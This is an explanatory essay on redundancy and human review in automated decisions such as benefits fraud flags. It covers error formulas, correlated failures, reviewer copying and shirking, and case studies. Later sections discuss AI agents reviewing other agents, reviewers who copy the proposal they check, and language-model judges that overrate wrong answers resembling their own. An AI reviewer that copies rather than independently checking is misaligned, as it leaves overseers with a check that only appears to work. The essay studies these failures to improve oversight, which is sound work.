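# Redundancy and human review as safeguards in high-stakes automated decisions

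## What is redundancy in a decision system, and what counts as human review?

A system has redundancy when a second component can do or check the same task as the first, so that one failure does not decide the outcome. Engineers design it into bridges and aircraft. Lawmakers and critics of automation have applied the idea to automated decisions, which are decisions about a person that a computer system makes or largely determines. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) lists loans, insurance, jobs, parole and social services among the matters such systems now help decide. The usual safeguard is a human somewhere in the process. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that more than forty government policies in the United States require human oversight of, or involvement in, some kind of algorithmic decision.

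It is harder to say whether that human protects the affected person (the one whose benefit, liberty, job, credit or treatment is at stake) the way a spare part protects an aircraft.

### Duplicates and checkers

The computer scientists van den Brand and Groote give the example of an engineer who puts up two support columns where one would carry the load. If each column fails with a probability of one in 100,000, and the structure fails only when both do, the probability that it fails is one in ten billion. That figure comes from multiplying the two probabilities, which is valid only if the columns fail independently. A bad batch of concrete could bring down both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several supposedly separate safeguards at once.

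The second column is a duplicate because it does the same job as the first. A checker does a different job. In *The Beauty of Redundancy*, an essay on aircraft design, Dulak (2026) mentions standby pumps and duplicate circuits alongside secondary inspections. But a standby pump moves fluid when the main pump stops, whereas an inspector examines work that somebody else has done and may find a fault in it.

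Decisions about people can be duplicated or checked. A duplicate would be a second official or program that reaches a conclusion from the claimant's file without seeing the first conclusion. If the two differ, at least one is wrong and someone should look again. A checker starts from the existing decision and tests whether it is justified. Checking usually takes less work because the checker doesn't have to rebuild the case, but the checker also sees the first answer before forming a view.

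Van den Brand and Groote point out that physical parts fail through wear, while software fails through errors that were there from the start, such as a typing mistake. A second copy of the program contains the same mistake, so a useful duplicate has to differ from the original in a way that makes it less likely to repeat its errors. A human checker is one obvious candidate.

### Where the idea comes from

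The mathematical treatment of redundancy goes back to John von Neumann's 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956. He treated error as "an essential part of the process" and asked how to get reliable results from parts that each fail some of the time. His basic method was to feed the same information into three identical machines and accept the majority result. If each machine errs with probability η, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. Machines that are each wrong 10% of the time would therefore produce a wrong majority 2.8% of the time.

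The part that counts the votes can fail too. If it fails with probability ε, the overall error probability is ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). In the same example, with ε = 0.01, this is about 3.7%. When ε reaches one sixth, the method stops working, and repeating it moves the error probability towards 50%.

Two of von Neumann's observations matter for human review. First, a simple network can be no more reliable than its last component. He got around this by spreading each message over a large bundle of lines, but an agency cannot easily do the same, because a claimant gets one decision. If an official makes the final decision, the official's mistakes reach the claimant however good the software is. Second, he assumed for simplicity that failures are independent, but said that assuming dependent failures would be "a good deal more realistic".

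Martin Landau, of the City University of New York, applied the idea of redundancy to government in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He opened it with an emergency landing he had been through, in which the pilot used other features of the aircraft to make up for a rudder problem. This was possible because "a commercial airliner is a very redundant system". Administrative reformers wanted government offices to have no such redundancy. Landau describes their ideal as an organisation of perfectly connected and perfectly reliable units, in passages quoted by *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on the military procurement blog Acquisition Talk. To show how much reliability this ideal demands, the post calculates that a process of 100 steps, each of which works 99% of the time and all of which must work, succeeds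 only 36.6% of the time.

Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) reproduces a passage in which Landau argues that an organisation with the "absolutely minimal number of parts" would have no means of detecting error. A second office can act as a backup, as a spare pump does on an aircraft, but it also supplies a second answer. Without that, there may be nothing to compare the first answer with.

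The analogy with machinery has a weak point, though, because people, unlike columns, might do less when they know there is a backup. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) objects that earlier work on the subject took agencies' behaviour as given and so left out collective-action problems. An official who believes that a program has already vetted a claim has a reason to check it less carefully, and the program's designer has a reason to tolerate more errors if an official will also check the claim.

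*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the law professor Danielle Keats Citron, describes how automation was affecting such checks in American government. Due process is the constitutional guarantee that the government will give people notice and a chance to be heard before it takes something important from them. States had adopted software largely to save money, much of it by cutting staff. Florida's Department of Children and Family Services cut its workforce by 43% after it automated public benefits. On Landau's view, some of those employees had provided the system's redundancy.

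Her main case was the Colorado Benefits Management System, which went live in September 2004. By April 2007, programmers had written more than 900 incorrect rules into it, and it had produced hundreds of thousands of wrong eligibility decisions and benefit calculations. The state's error rate for food stamp decisions rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. These errors occurred even though eligibility workers reviewed the software's recommendations and issued the final decisions.

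### Four places for a person to stand

For example, a welfare agency might use a computer system to score every benefit claim for signs of fraud. When the score passes a threshold, the system flags the claim as fraudulent and payment stops. The agency wants a person involved in the process, and there are four places to put one.

| Position | When the person acts | Claims the person sees | The payment meanwhile |
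| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding with the system's advice | Before there is a decision | Every claim the official handles | Continues until the official stops it |
| Approving | After the system proposes a stop, before it takes effect | Flagged claims | Continues until the official approves the stop |
| Hearing an appeal | After the stop | Flagged claims whose claimants object | Has already stopped |
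| Auditing a sample | Later, sometimes much later | Whatever the auditor draws, flagged or not | Stays as the system left it |

An official who decides with advice uses the score as one piece of evidence among others, like a doctor who consults a diagnostic program before making a diagnosis. If the official adopts the score every time, the decision is in practice automated, even if the agency formally assigns it to the official.

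With approval, an official reviews the system's output before it takes effect. Colorado's eligibility workers had this role. The main advantage is that claimants keep their money during the review, but someone has to review every flagged claim, including the easy ones.

When review happens on appeal, the system acts first and a person examines the result only if someone complains. Citron gives the example of Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. A provider bills for twelve services where state policy generally covers ten. The software pays for ten without checking whether exceptional circumstances justify the other two, and the provider has to ask for a review. A hospital billing office can probably do that, but it is much harder for someone who does not know there is anything to contest. A federal data-matching program wrongly identified some people as parents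 who owed child support, and some of them received no notice before the authorities took money from their wages.

Auditors check a sample of decisions. Companies often arrange their controls in what Caetano and colleagues call three lines of defence: front-line staff who deal with customers, a compliance department that checks on them, and internal auditors who report to the board. Most claims never enter the auditors' sample, so auditors do little for any one claimant, but they are well placed to notice that a rule is wrong. When Colorado's state auditor sampled the new system's output, 72% of the food stamp applications and 41% of the Medicaid cases had at least one error.

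An agency can use several of these positions together. For example, officials could approve the stops, hear appeals from claimants who still object, and audit a sample of all decisions.

### What counts as review

In human review, a person with the authority to change an automated decision examines it, before or after it takes effect. This definition excludes approval without examination and examination by someone who lacks that authority, though agencies might like to count both.

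Human review requires the authority to change a result, so an official who can see that the result is wrong but can do nothing about it does not count as a reviewer. In 2005 Florida required people to apply for benefits through an online form whose menu had no option for a relative applying on behalf of a child, although state law allowed such applications. Eligibility workers could not overrule the form because there was no other way to apply. Colorado's workers had a similar problem, and entered fictitious data to get around incorrect rules while they waited for programmers to fix them. They were correcting the system's errors, but no agency should want a safeguard that depends on entering false data.

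Examination requires that a reviewer open the file before signing it and that the file contain something to examine. Calo and Citron recall in *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) that early benefits systems often lacked audit trails, the records that let a reviewer trace the reason for a decision. Without an audit trail, a hearing officer can either redo the case from scratch or accept the computer's decision. Citron expected officers to accept it, since they tend to presume that computers do not make mistakes. This is one form of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to treat the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, without adequate checking.

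Other writers define human review differently. Crootof and colleagues define a "human in the loop" as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm. They deliberately do not require the individual to be effective, because laws regularly put people into automated processes without making sure they can do the job, and a narrower definition would leave those cases out. Some definitions exclude rubber-stamping, and statutes set their own tests.

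It seems best to separate whether a decision is reviewed from how well it is reviewed, and to measure the quality of review with two rates. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects. The wrongful override rate is the share of its right decisions that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Both rates are zero for a reviewer who approves everything, just as they would be with no reviewer.

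### Wrongful denials and wrongful grants

A benefits system can make two kinds of error. A wrongful denial refuses or stops a payment to someone entitled to it, and a wrongful grant pays someone who is not. Colorado's software made both. It denied Medicaid to patients with breast and cervical cancer using income and asset limits that no law authorised, and it denied Medicaid to pregnant women. It also gave food stamps to college students who did not work the twenty hours a week that federal law required. Unlike the cancer patients, these students had no reason to complain about the error.

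Suppose the imaginary agency handles 10,000 claims a month, 300 of them fraudulent, and the system flags 400 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent and 200 are honest. The system has made 300 mistakes, because 200 honest claimants have lost their payments and 100 fraudulent claims have gone through. If the agency adds an appeal, every honest claimant uses it, and the hearing officer never errs, the 100 fraudulent claims still go uncorrected, because claimants who were paid have no reason to appeal. If only a quarter of the honest claimants appeal, the officer can correct at most 50 of the 300 mistakes.

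The same is true of an official who approves stops before they take effect, if that official sees only flagged claims. A review confined to denials can only turn denials into grants. Any new errors the reviewer introduces are therefore wrongful grants, as when a fraudulent claimant deceives a hearing officer into restoring a payment. To find the wrongful grants the system has already made, someone would have to review some of the 9,600 claims it let pass.

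One-sided review may still be the right choice. A family that loses a month's income can lose its home, while a wrongful payment costs the treasury a month's benefit, so an agency might reasonably have its reviewers check only denials. But it should know that it has made this choice. If it learns about its errors only from appeals, it will hear only about cases where it was too strict, and it could relax the threshold again and again without seeing the resulting wrongful payments. Appeals also miss some wrongful denials. The Florida relatives who found no option for themselves on the menu could not complete an application, so they had no decision to appeal.

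For a claimant whose payment has just stopped, three questions matter most. Would a reviewer notice the mistake, and how often would the same reviewer overturn a correct decision? What happens to people in the claimant's position when an agency removes the reviewer? Does the agency owe the claimant a human decision if its system is cheaper or makes fewer mistakes than its officials?

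## When does a second check reduce error?

A reviewer corrects some of a system's mistakes and spoils some of its right decisions, so review helps only if the first number is larger than the second. Let m be the machine's error rate, d the catch rate and f the wrongful override rate. The machine's mistakes that survive review make up m(1 − d) of all decisions. The reviewer's own mistakes make up (1 − m)f, because a reviewer can only spoil a decision that was right to begin with. The error rate after review is therefore

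m(1 − d) + (1 − m)f.

The results below are per 10,000 decisions, for a reviewer who catches 60% of the machine's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct decisions. These rates are illustrative, and real reviewers vary a great deal.

| Machine's errors | Errors the reviewer corrects | Errors the reviewer adds | Errors after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 (10%) | 600 | 180 | 580 (5.8%) |
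| 500 (5%) | 300 | 190 | 390 (3.9%) |
| 200 (2%) | 120 | 196 | 276 (2.76%) |
| 100 (1%) | 60 | 198 | 238 (2.38%) |

This reviewer removes nearly half of the errors when the machine errs 10% of the time, but increases the error rate when the machine errs 2% of the time.

### The break-even point

Review leaves the error rate unchanged when it corrects as many mistakes as it introduces, which means md = (1 − m)f, or m = f/(d + f). For this reviewer, that is 0.02/0.62, or about 3.2%. Review reduces error if the machine's error rate is higher than that and increases error if it is lower.

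The reviewer is equally careful in the top and bottom rows of the table, but a better machine leaves fewer mistakes to correct and more correct decisions to wrongly override. If the machine were perfect, the error rate after review would be f, or 2%, and the reviewer would have caused every error. To reduce errors when the machine errs 2% of the time, a reviewer with the same catch rate would have to wrongly override fewer than about 1.2% of correct decisions. In practice the catch rate may fall too, since the mistakes that a better machine still makes are probably hard to spot.

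Whether review reduces error depends on which cases m describes. The imaginary welfare agency's system made 300 mistakes in 10,000 claims, an error rate of 3%, which is just below the break-even point. If an official with these rates reviewed every claim, they would correct 180 mistakes and add 194, raising the total to 314. But half of the 400 flagged claims were honest. If the official reviewed only the flagged claims, they would restore payments to 120 of the 200 honest claimants and wrongly clear 4 of the 200 fraudulent ones, reducing the total to 184. A low overall error rate is therefore not a reason to stop reviewing the decisions that go against people.

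The formula also gives all errors equal weight. Reviewing denials corrects some wrongful denials but introduces some wrongful grants, and an agency may consider a wrongful denial k times as harmful as a wrongful grant. The break-even point is then f/(kd + f). If k is 10, it drops from 3.2% to 0.33%, so the review is worth having, leaving aside its cost, even if only one denial in 300 is wrong.

### Errors that coincide

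Suppose the agency uses a duplicate instead, and whenever the two answers differ, someone investigates until they find the right one. With a yes-or-no decision, a mistake now survives only if both go wrong on the same claim. If their error rates are p and q, the chance of that is

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)),

where ρ is the error correlation. It is 0 if the two err independently and 1 if they always err together. The first term is the chance that independent checkers would both fail, and the second is the excess that comes from failing on the same cases.

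If two checkers are each wrong on 10% of claims and their errors are independent, they are both wrong on 1% of claims. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, they are both wrong on 5.5%. The second checker then catches about half as many of the first one's errors, even though each is as accurate as before.

At these error rates, about 6% of the claims on which the correlated checkers agree are wrong, compared with about 1.2% for independent checkers. The agency might not notice, because the correlated pair disagrees on only 9% of claims instead of 18%, which halves the number of investigations and looks like an improvement.

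Errors can also be negatively correlated if the second checker is strong where the first is weak. The two would then fail together on fewer than 1% of claims. An agency that picks a reviewer to complement its software is hoping for this.

Positive correlation often comes from a common-cause failure. For example, an employer might report one person's wages under another person's name. A program that reads the wage record will conclude that the second person has undeclared income, and so will an official who reads the same record, however carefully. A third check of the same record would not help. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), Norman describes a DC-10 airliner whose three redundant hydraulic lines all ran through the same part of the fuselage, where an accident destroyed them together.

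In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) distinguishes failures with a common external cause from cascading failures, in which one component's failure brings down another. The DC-10 lines failed from a common external cause. In a cascading failure, an engine might catch fire and destroy the engine beside it, so a spare part can itself add to the danger.

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, an article about guarding nuclear sites, uses aircraft engines to show that adding backups can lower or raise risk. In a passage reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, he assumes that 40% of engine failures disable all the other engines too. Suppose also that each engine has a 1% chance of failing and that the aircraft can fly on one. The chance of a crash is then 1% with one engine, about 0.8% with two and about 1.2% with three.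 The third engine raises the risk because the added chance of a failure that disables every engine outweighs the small benefit of another spare. Sagan reports that Boeing used an analysis of this kind when it decided to put two engines on the 777.

### Twenty-seven programs

In N-version programming, people write the same program separately, several versions run side by side, and the majority answer is used. Software engineers hoped this would avoid shared faults. Its reliability depends on the assumption that people who work separately make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

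Knight and Leveson had students write 27 programs from a single specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. They accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests, and they used different tests for each one so that a common set would not filter out the same faults from every program. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

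Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the cases. Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies about 126 such cases if the programs had failed independently. On two of the cases, eight programs failed.

Some pairs of programs never failed together, while others shared many failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of those and 613 others. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably not have shared any. By the formula above, their error correlation was about 0.59, even though different students at different universities wrote them.

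Several programmers misunderstood the same things, and about half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer overlooked one of the ways in which three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused these errors. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems made several of the same mistakes as the others.

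One proposed explanation for why separate checkers make the same errors is that some parts of a problem are harder than others for everybody. If that is right, separating the checkers is not enough. For example, a self-employed claimant's irregular earnings may be difficult for both a program and an official to assess, even if neither has seen the other's work.

The experiment was limited to short programs, of 327 to 1,004 lines, that all dealt with one problem. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other software, and that it did not show N-version programming to be useless. The 1,255 shared failures were only about 0.13% of the cases, but the experiment does show that multiplying the separate failure rates can give far too optimistic an answer. Some proponents of the method objected, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*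 accused them of making inaccurate statements about the work. The question has become more practical again because, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out, language models have made extra versions much cheaper to write.

It can be very hard to show that two checkers err independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. A benefits agency can test the assumption more easily because its errors are more common. If two checkers each err on 10% of claims and the agency can find the right answers for a sample of 1,000, it should expect about 10 shared errors if the checkers are independent and about 55 if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.5. Finding those answers without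 relying on either checker is the difficult part.

### Letting the reviewer see the answer

An official who approves stopped payments sees the machine's answer first, so the catch rate and the wrongful override rate depend partly on how often the official simply accepts that answer.

Suppose the official adopts the machine's answer without thinking in 80% of cases, chosen at random, and judges the rest as before. Both rates fall to a fifth, the catch rate from 60% to 12% and the wrongful override rate from 2% to 0.4%. Review now reduces a machine error rate of 10% only to about 9.2%, instead of 5.8%.

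Since the catch rate d and the wrongful override rate f shrink in proportion, the break-even point stays at 3.2%. Copying the machine's answer moves the error rate after review back towards the machine's own, which reduces both the benefit of a helpful review and the damage from a harmful one. With a machine that errs 2% of the time, the error rate after review is about 2.15% instead of 2.76%. Real officials presumably don't defer at random, and if they defer most when the machine's answer is plausible but wrong, the catch rate will fall further than the wrongful override rate.

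One way to keep reviewers from copying the machine's answer is to have them commit to their own before they see it. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) compares several such arrangements in a mathematical model. In one example, an AI agent proposes a yes-or-no answer, three other agents review it, and all four vote. Each agent alone is wrong 10% of the time. On a tenth of the tasks, the agents are either all right or all wrong, and on the rest their errors are independent. Reviewers copy the proposal with some probability unless they vote without seeing it.

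| | Blind vote, or exposed vote with no copying | Exposed vote, reviewers copy 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong final decisions | 3.52% | 9.64% |
| Tasks on which all reviewers agree with the proposal | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong proposals that all three reviewers approve | 10.1% | 59.6% |

With this much copying, four agents do barely better than one. Even in the blind vote, all three reviewers approve about one wrong proposal in ten. If the agents' errors were fully independent, they would all approve only one in a thousand. Nearly all of these approvals therefore come from the shared errors, which blinding cannot remove.

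Wang's model also includes serial review, in which each reviewer sees only the previous reviewer's answer and the last one decides. The model's rules imply that a chain of equally accurate agents is wrong 10% of the time, regardless of its length or how often they copy. This is because the last reviewer gives either a private answer, which is wrong 10% of the time, or a copy of an earlier answer that was no better. When five reviewers handle a file, only one of them may have made an independent decision. A serial check can do better if the reviewer tests the earlier reasoning and finds the fault in it, but the model has no such step.

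An agency cannot tell from its ordinary records whether its reviewers copy the machine's errors or tend to make the same errors on their own. Suppose the machine and a reviewer are each wrong on 10% of tasks. If the reviewer never copies but their errors have a correlation of 0.8, they disagree on 3.6% of tasks. If the reviewer's own errors are independent of the machine's but the reviewer copies its answer 80% of the time, the disagreement rate and the pattern of right and wrong answers are the same. But if the agency hides the machine's answer from the reviewer, disagreement rises to 18% in the copying case and stays at 3.6% in the shared-error case. So an agency could test for copying by hiding the machine's answer in a sample of cases and checking whether disagreement rises.

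Copying matters most where agencies send only disagreements to a human, because a reviewer who copies a wrong decision keeps it from reaching that person. Wang considers also sending a random quarter of the unanimous cases. This helps only if the human's error rate is lower than the error rate among those cases. In the 80% copying example, about 6.5% of the unanimous decisions are wrong, so a human who errs 20% of the time and has the final word would add more errors than they correct.

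Such a human can still be valuable elsewhere. Wang assumes that humans err 20% of the time and agents 10%, and that a human decision costs four times as much as an agent's, then looks for the most accurate arrangement within a fixed budget. With a 50% chance of copying and no shared errors, the best arrangement is one agent checked by six blind agents. When the agents' errors are identical, it is better to have a human make the proposal, an agent review it blind, and a second human settle any disagreement. Humans improve accuracy here despite their higher error rate because Wang assumes that their errors are independent of the agents' and of each other's.

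Wang's result depends heavily on that assumption, which Wang has not tested on real people. Only AI reviewers copy in the model, and Wang lists human copying of agents' advice among the things that field studies would need to measure. Seeing the machine's answer can also help a reviewer, because it may contain information the reviewer lacks, and a less accurate person may do well to move towards it. But Wang shows that in a simple averaging problem, an organisation can get the same benefit by collecting both answers privately and giving more weight to the more accurate one.

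### Checkers who rely on each other

The formulas above treat each checker's diligence as fixed, but people may take less care when they know there is a backup. Sagan calls this social shirking. It can arise in organisations because people and agencies are, in a phrase Farnam Street quotes, "backup systems that are aware of one another".

Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors, independently, would together catch 84%. But if each becomes less careful and catches only 37%, the pair would catch about 60%, the same as one reviewer did alone, though the agency now pays two. If their catch rates fall any further, the pair would catch fewer errors than the single reviewer did.

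Norman offers the Genesis spacecraft as an example. It crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that the fault survived partly because there were so many reviewers, but it could also have survived if they had all relied on the same faulty document.

Sagan also describes overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they believe a backup will protect them. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. The booster joint that failed had two rubber seals (O-rings). Managers at the booster's manufacturer first wanted to postpone the launch because of the cold, but they changed their minds after an official reminded them of the second O-ring, and the cold disabled both. Sagan's reading is controversial, since other accounts put more weight on pressure to launch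 or on a culture in which engineers had come to accept known risks.

A welfare agency could make the same mistake by trusting its reviewers and loosening its standards for the software. If reviewers catch 60% of the software's errors and wrongly override 2% of its correct decisions, review reduces a 10% error rate to 5.8%. But if the agency then lets the software's error rate rise to about 21%, the error rate after review will be back to 10%.

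The benefit of adding guards depends on how much each guard slackens when others are added. In Sagan's numerical example, one guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If any one of them can stop an attack, the force is most effective with two guards, at 84%, and completely ineffective with six. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that this result depends on subtracting a fixed amount for each extra guard. If each extra guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force reaches about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly after that. With a multiplier of 0.95, the force's effectiveness rises to nearly 100% as guards are added. There was no public data to show which assumption was right.

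Bunn also gives reasons why extra people might make each other more effective. Guards who think they can win are less likely to run away, and a larger force can apply a two-person rule, under which nobody handles a critical task alone. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's mechanisms and found that common-cause failures could make extra guards counterproductive. Shirking wasted effort and made those failures worse, whereas overcompensation did not backfire by itself. The simulation assumes Sagan's hypotheses, so it can show what would follow from them but not how strong the mechanisms are in a real guard force or benefits office.

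Bunn suggested finding out by running mock attacks against forces of different sizes. An agency could similarly give files with known errors to one reviewer and then to two, and count how many errors get through each time.

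## What can a person catch that a second machine would miss?

An agency that adds a human reviewer instead of a second program expects people and programs to make different mistakes. That might be true because people reason differently, but a simpler explanation is that a reviewer can find out things that are not in the file.

### Catherine Taylor's background check

In April 2010, Catherine Taylor and her husband reached the top of the waiting list for a federal housing voucher in Benton, Arkansas. The local housing authority had to screen them for violent or drug-related behaviour and sex offences, so an official ran their details through Tenant Tracker, an automated records service. Taylor later sued the company, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas described the events in *Taylor v. Tenant Tracker Inc* (2011).

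The report on Taylor had five criminal entries. Two concerned a Chantel Taylor, whom a Florida court had convicted of aggravated child abuse. The search had included her because "Chantel" might be a variant or alias of "Catherine". The other three concerned a different Catherine Taylor, with convictions in Illinois for theft, forgery and drug possession. Both women shared the applicant's date of birth.

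The official, Wanda Taylor (not related to the applicant), read the report with the couple in front of her. The name "Chantel" made her doubt the Florida entries. The Illinois entries listed a tattoo on the left ankle, so she checked the applicant's ankle and found none. The authority approved the family that day. Midpage's *Catherine Taylor v. Tenant Tracker, Inc* (2013), a summary of the appeal, reports that the authority resolved its doubts in five to ten minutes. The next day Tenant Tracker ran another search with more identifying details and found no criminal record.

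The Taylors never received a voucher, but that was only because Catherine Taylor had found a job and the family no longer met the income rules, not because of the false report. She lost the lawsuit because the district court saw no evidence of negligence, and she lost the appeal because she could not show actual damages.

A rule requiring first names to match would have removed the Florida entries without a human. The Illinois entries were harder, because any program that compared only names and birth dates would have made the same match, however many times the authority ran it. The official caught the mistake because she could check the applicant's ankle for the tattoo described in the report, which she could not have done from a back office.

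But the later search also cleared Taylor, without anyone looking at her ankle. Both the official and that search relied on extra information. The official's advantage was that she noticed something odd, knew what would settle it and could check on the spot.

### Where a person's independence comes from

Crootof and colleagues describe three corrective roles for a human in an automated process. Error correction fixes a decision that is factually wrong. Situational correction adjusts a decision that would be right in most cases but is wrong in a particular person's circumstances. Bias correction changes a conclusion that may be statistically accurate for its data but reflects a systemic bias that conflicts with social values.

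A reviewer who corrects factual errors often relies on facts outside the record. The affected person is a good source of these because they may know exactly what went wrong. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Eighth Circuit Holds Consumer Reporting Agency's Reliance on Official Court Website Satisfies* (2026) describes the case of Austin Fraase, whose background check for a job with the parks district in Fargo, North Dakota, included his twin brother's speeding ticket. Twins usually share a surname and a birthday, so a second program that compared those details would probably have made the same mistake, but Fraase could have told a reviewer that the ticket was his brother's.

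The reviewer still needs some way to test the explanation, because someone with a real conviction could also blame a twin or a namesake. Besides asking the applicant whether she had a criminal history, Wanda Taylor looked for the tattoo.

Situational correction depends on recognising that a case differs from those the system was built for. Crootof and colleagues imagine a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. That assumption fails for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. A second model developed with similar patient data would probably be based on the same assumption, but a doctor who knows the patient can see that the estimate does not apply.

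Once somebody has noticed the exception, the hospital can add a question about transfusions to its form, and the software can handle the next such patient. People therefore have the greatest advantage with exceptions that nobody anticipated. But reviewers can easily make too many exceptions, because every case is unusual in some way. Crootof and colleagues warn that if reviewers tailor decisions by default, the system no longer treats like cases alike. Such reviewers would probably also have a high wrongful override rate.

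People can also question the rule itself. Colorado's software denied Medicaid to cancer patients by applying unlawful limits. A second program with the same limits would have denied the same patients, but an official who knew the law could have seen that the limits were wrong.

A model that learns from data may learn to predict the wrong thing. Suppose the welfare agency builds its fraud score from past investigations, and investigators spent most of their time in one neighbourhood. The score will partly predict where investigators went. If the agency builds a second model from the same files, the two may agree closely because they share this flaw, and their agreement will look like confirmation that the score predicts fraud.

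Correcting bias begins with this kind of doubt. Crootof and colleagues give the example of facial recognition, which researchers have found to be less accurate for Black women than for White men. They suggest that lawmakers in the European Union and Colorado may have wanted people to verify the matches because they were concerned about unequal treatment. Human review only helps if the reviewers do not have the same difficulty with the same faces.

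Finally, a reviewer can report a pattern of errors to someone who can fix the cause. If a faulty rule wrongly stops 500 payments a month, a reviewer who catches 60% of these errors restores 300 payments, but 200 families still go without money each month. A report that gets the rule changed would help all 500. Software can count how often officials override each rule, but it usually takes someone who has read the files to work out why.

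A records check had confused Catherine Taylor with the Illinois woman before, and she had already sued two other reporting companies. Wanda Taylor settled one application with her notes in the margin, but fixing that file could not stop another company from making the same match.

### Would a second model do?

Instead of hiring reviewers, an agency could have a model from one company check a model from another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how often large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make the same mistakes.

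They used two public leaderboards that record models' answers to multiple-choice questions. One, from the AI platform Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other, Stanford's Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer.

When two models on Helm both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among each question's three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. On Hugging Face the average was 42%, against about 13% for random picks. One pair on Helm, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

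An agency that investigates only disagreements would therefore miss about 60% of the cases where two models both get a Helm-like question wrong. With a yes-or-no decision, it would miss all of them, because there is only one wrong answer. The measure does not show how often both models are wrong on the same question, which the error correlation in the earlier formula describes.

Models from the same company had more similar errors on both leaderboards. On Hugging Face, where the researchers had more technical details, models of similar size or with the same base architecture also had more similar errors. Buying from different companies would not solve the problem of shared errors, because more accurate models also had more similar errors. The Helm regression implies that when two models from different companies are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time if both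 have average accuracy, and about 74% of the time if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

That is a problem for an agency, which would want the two best models it could get. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The newest models in the hiring test described below date from 2024, so the numbers may differ for current models, but the trend with accuracy gives no reason to expect their errors to be more independent.

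The researchers also had one model judge other models' answers, much as an automated checker would. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. This overrating was often greater for models from the judge's own company. Judges underrated more accurate models because they could not recognize a right answer to a question they got wrong themselves.

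In the hiring test, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human one as the model's error. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. In a simulated market of 20 employers using a range of models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, though some may have been a poor fit.

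The hiring result is weaker evidence than the leaderboards, because how well someone fits a job is partly a matter of opinion. If the models gave similar ratings that were reasonable but differed from the human raters', the calculation would count them as shared errors.

### Shared difficulty or shared origins?

Two models may fail on the same questions just because those questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that earlier studies, including the one by Kim and colleagues, did not allow for this. (Garg is an author of both.) They reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a method from educational testing called item response theory. In its simplest form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

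Φ(aθ + d),

where θ is the model's ability, d reflects how easy the question is, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers compared each model's actual answers with these predictions and looked for correlation in what was left over. Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

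But the method has to infer a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. If the models all share a blind spot, the method will count the question as hard and miss the blind spot. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, the leftover correlations looked like noise, even though models from one company probably have a lot in common. The correlations reappeared as they added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

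Jo and colleagues conclude that the models on Hugging Face share some errors for reasons other than difficulty, because those models fell into two clusters that matched their developers and model families better than their strengths in particular subjects. They leave open whether the same is true of the models on Helm.

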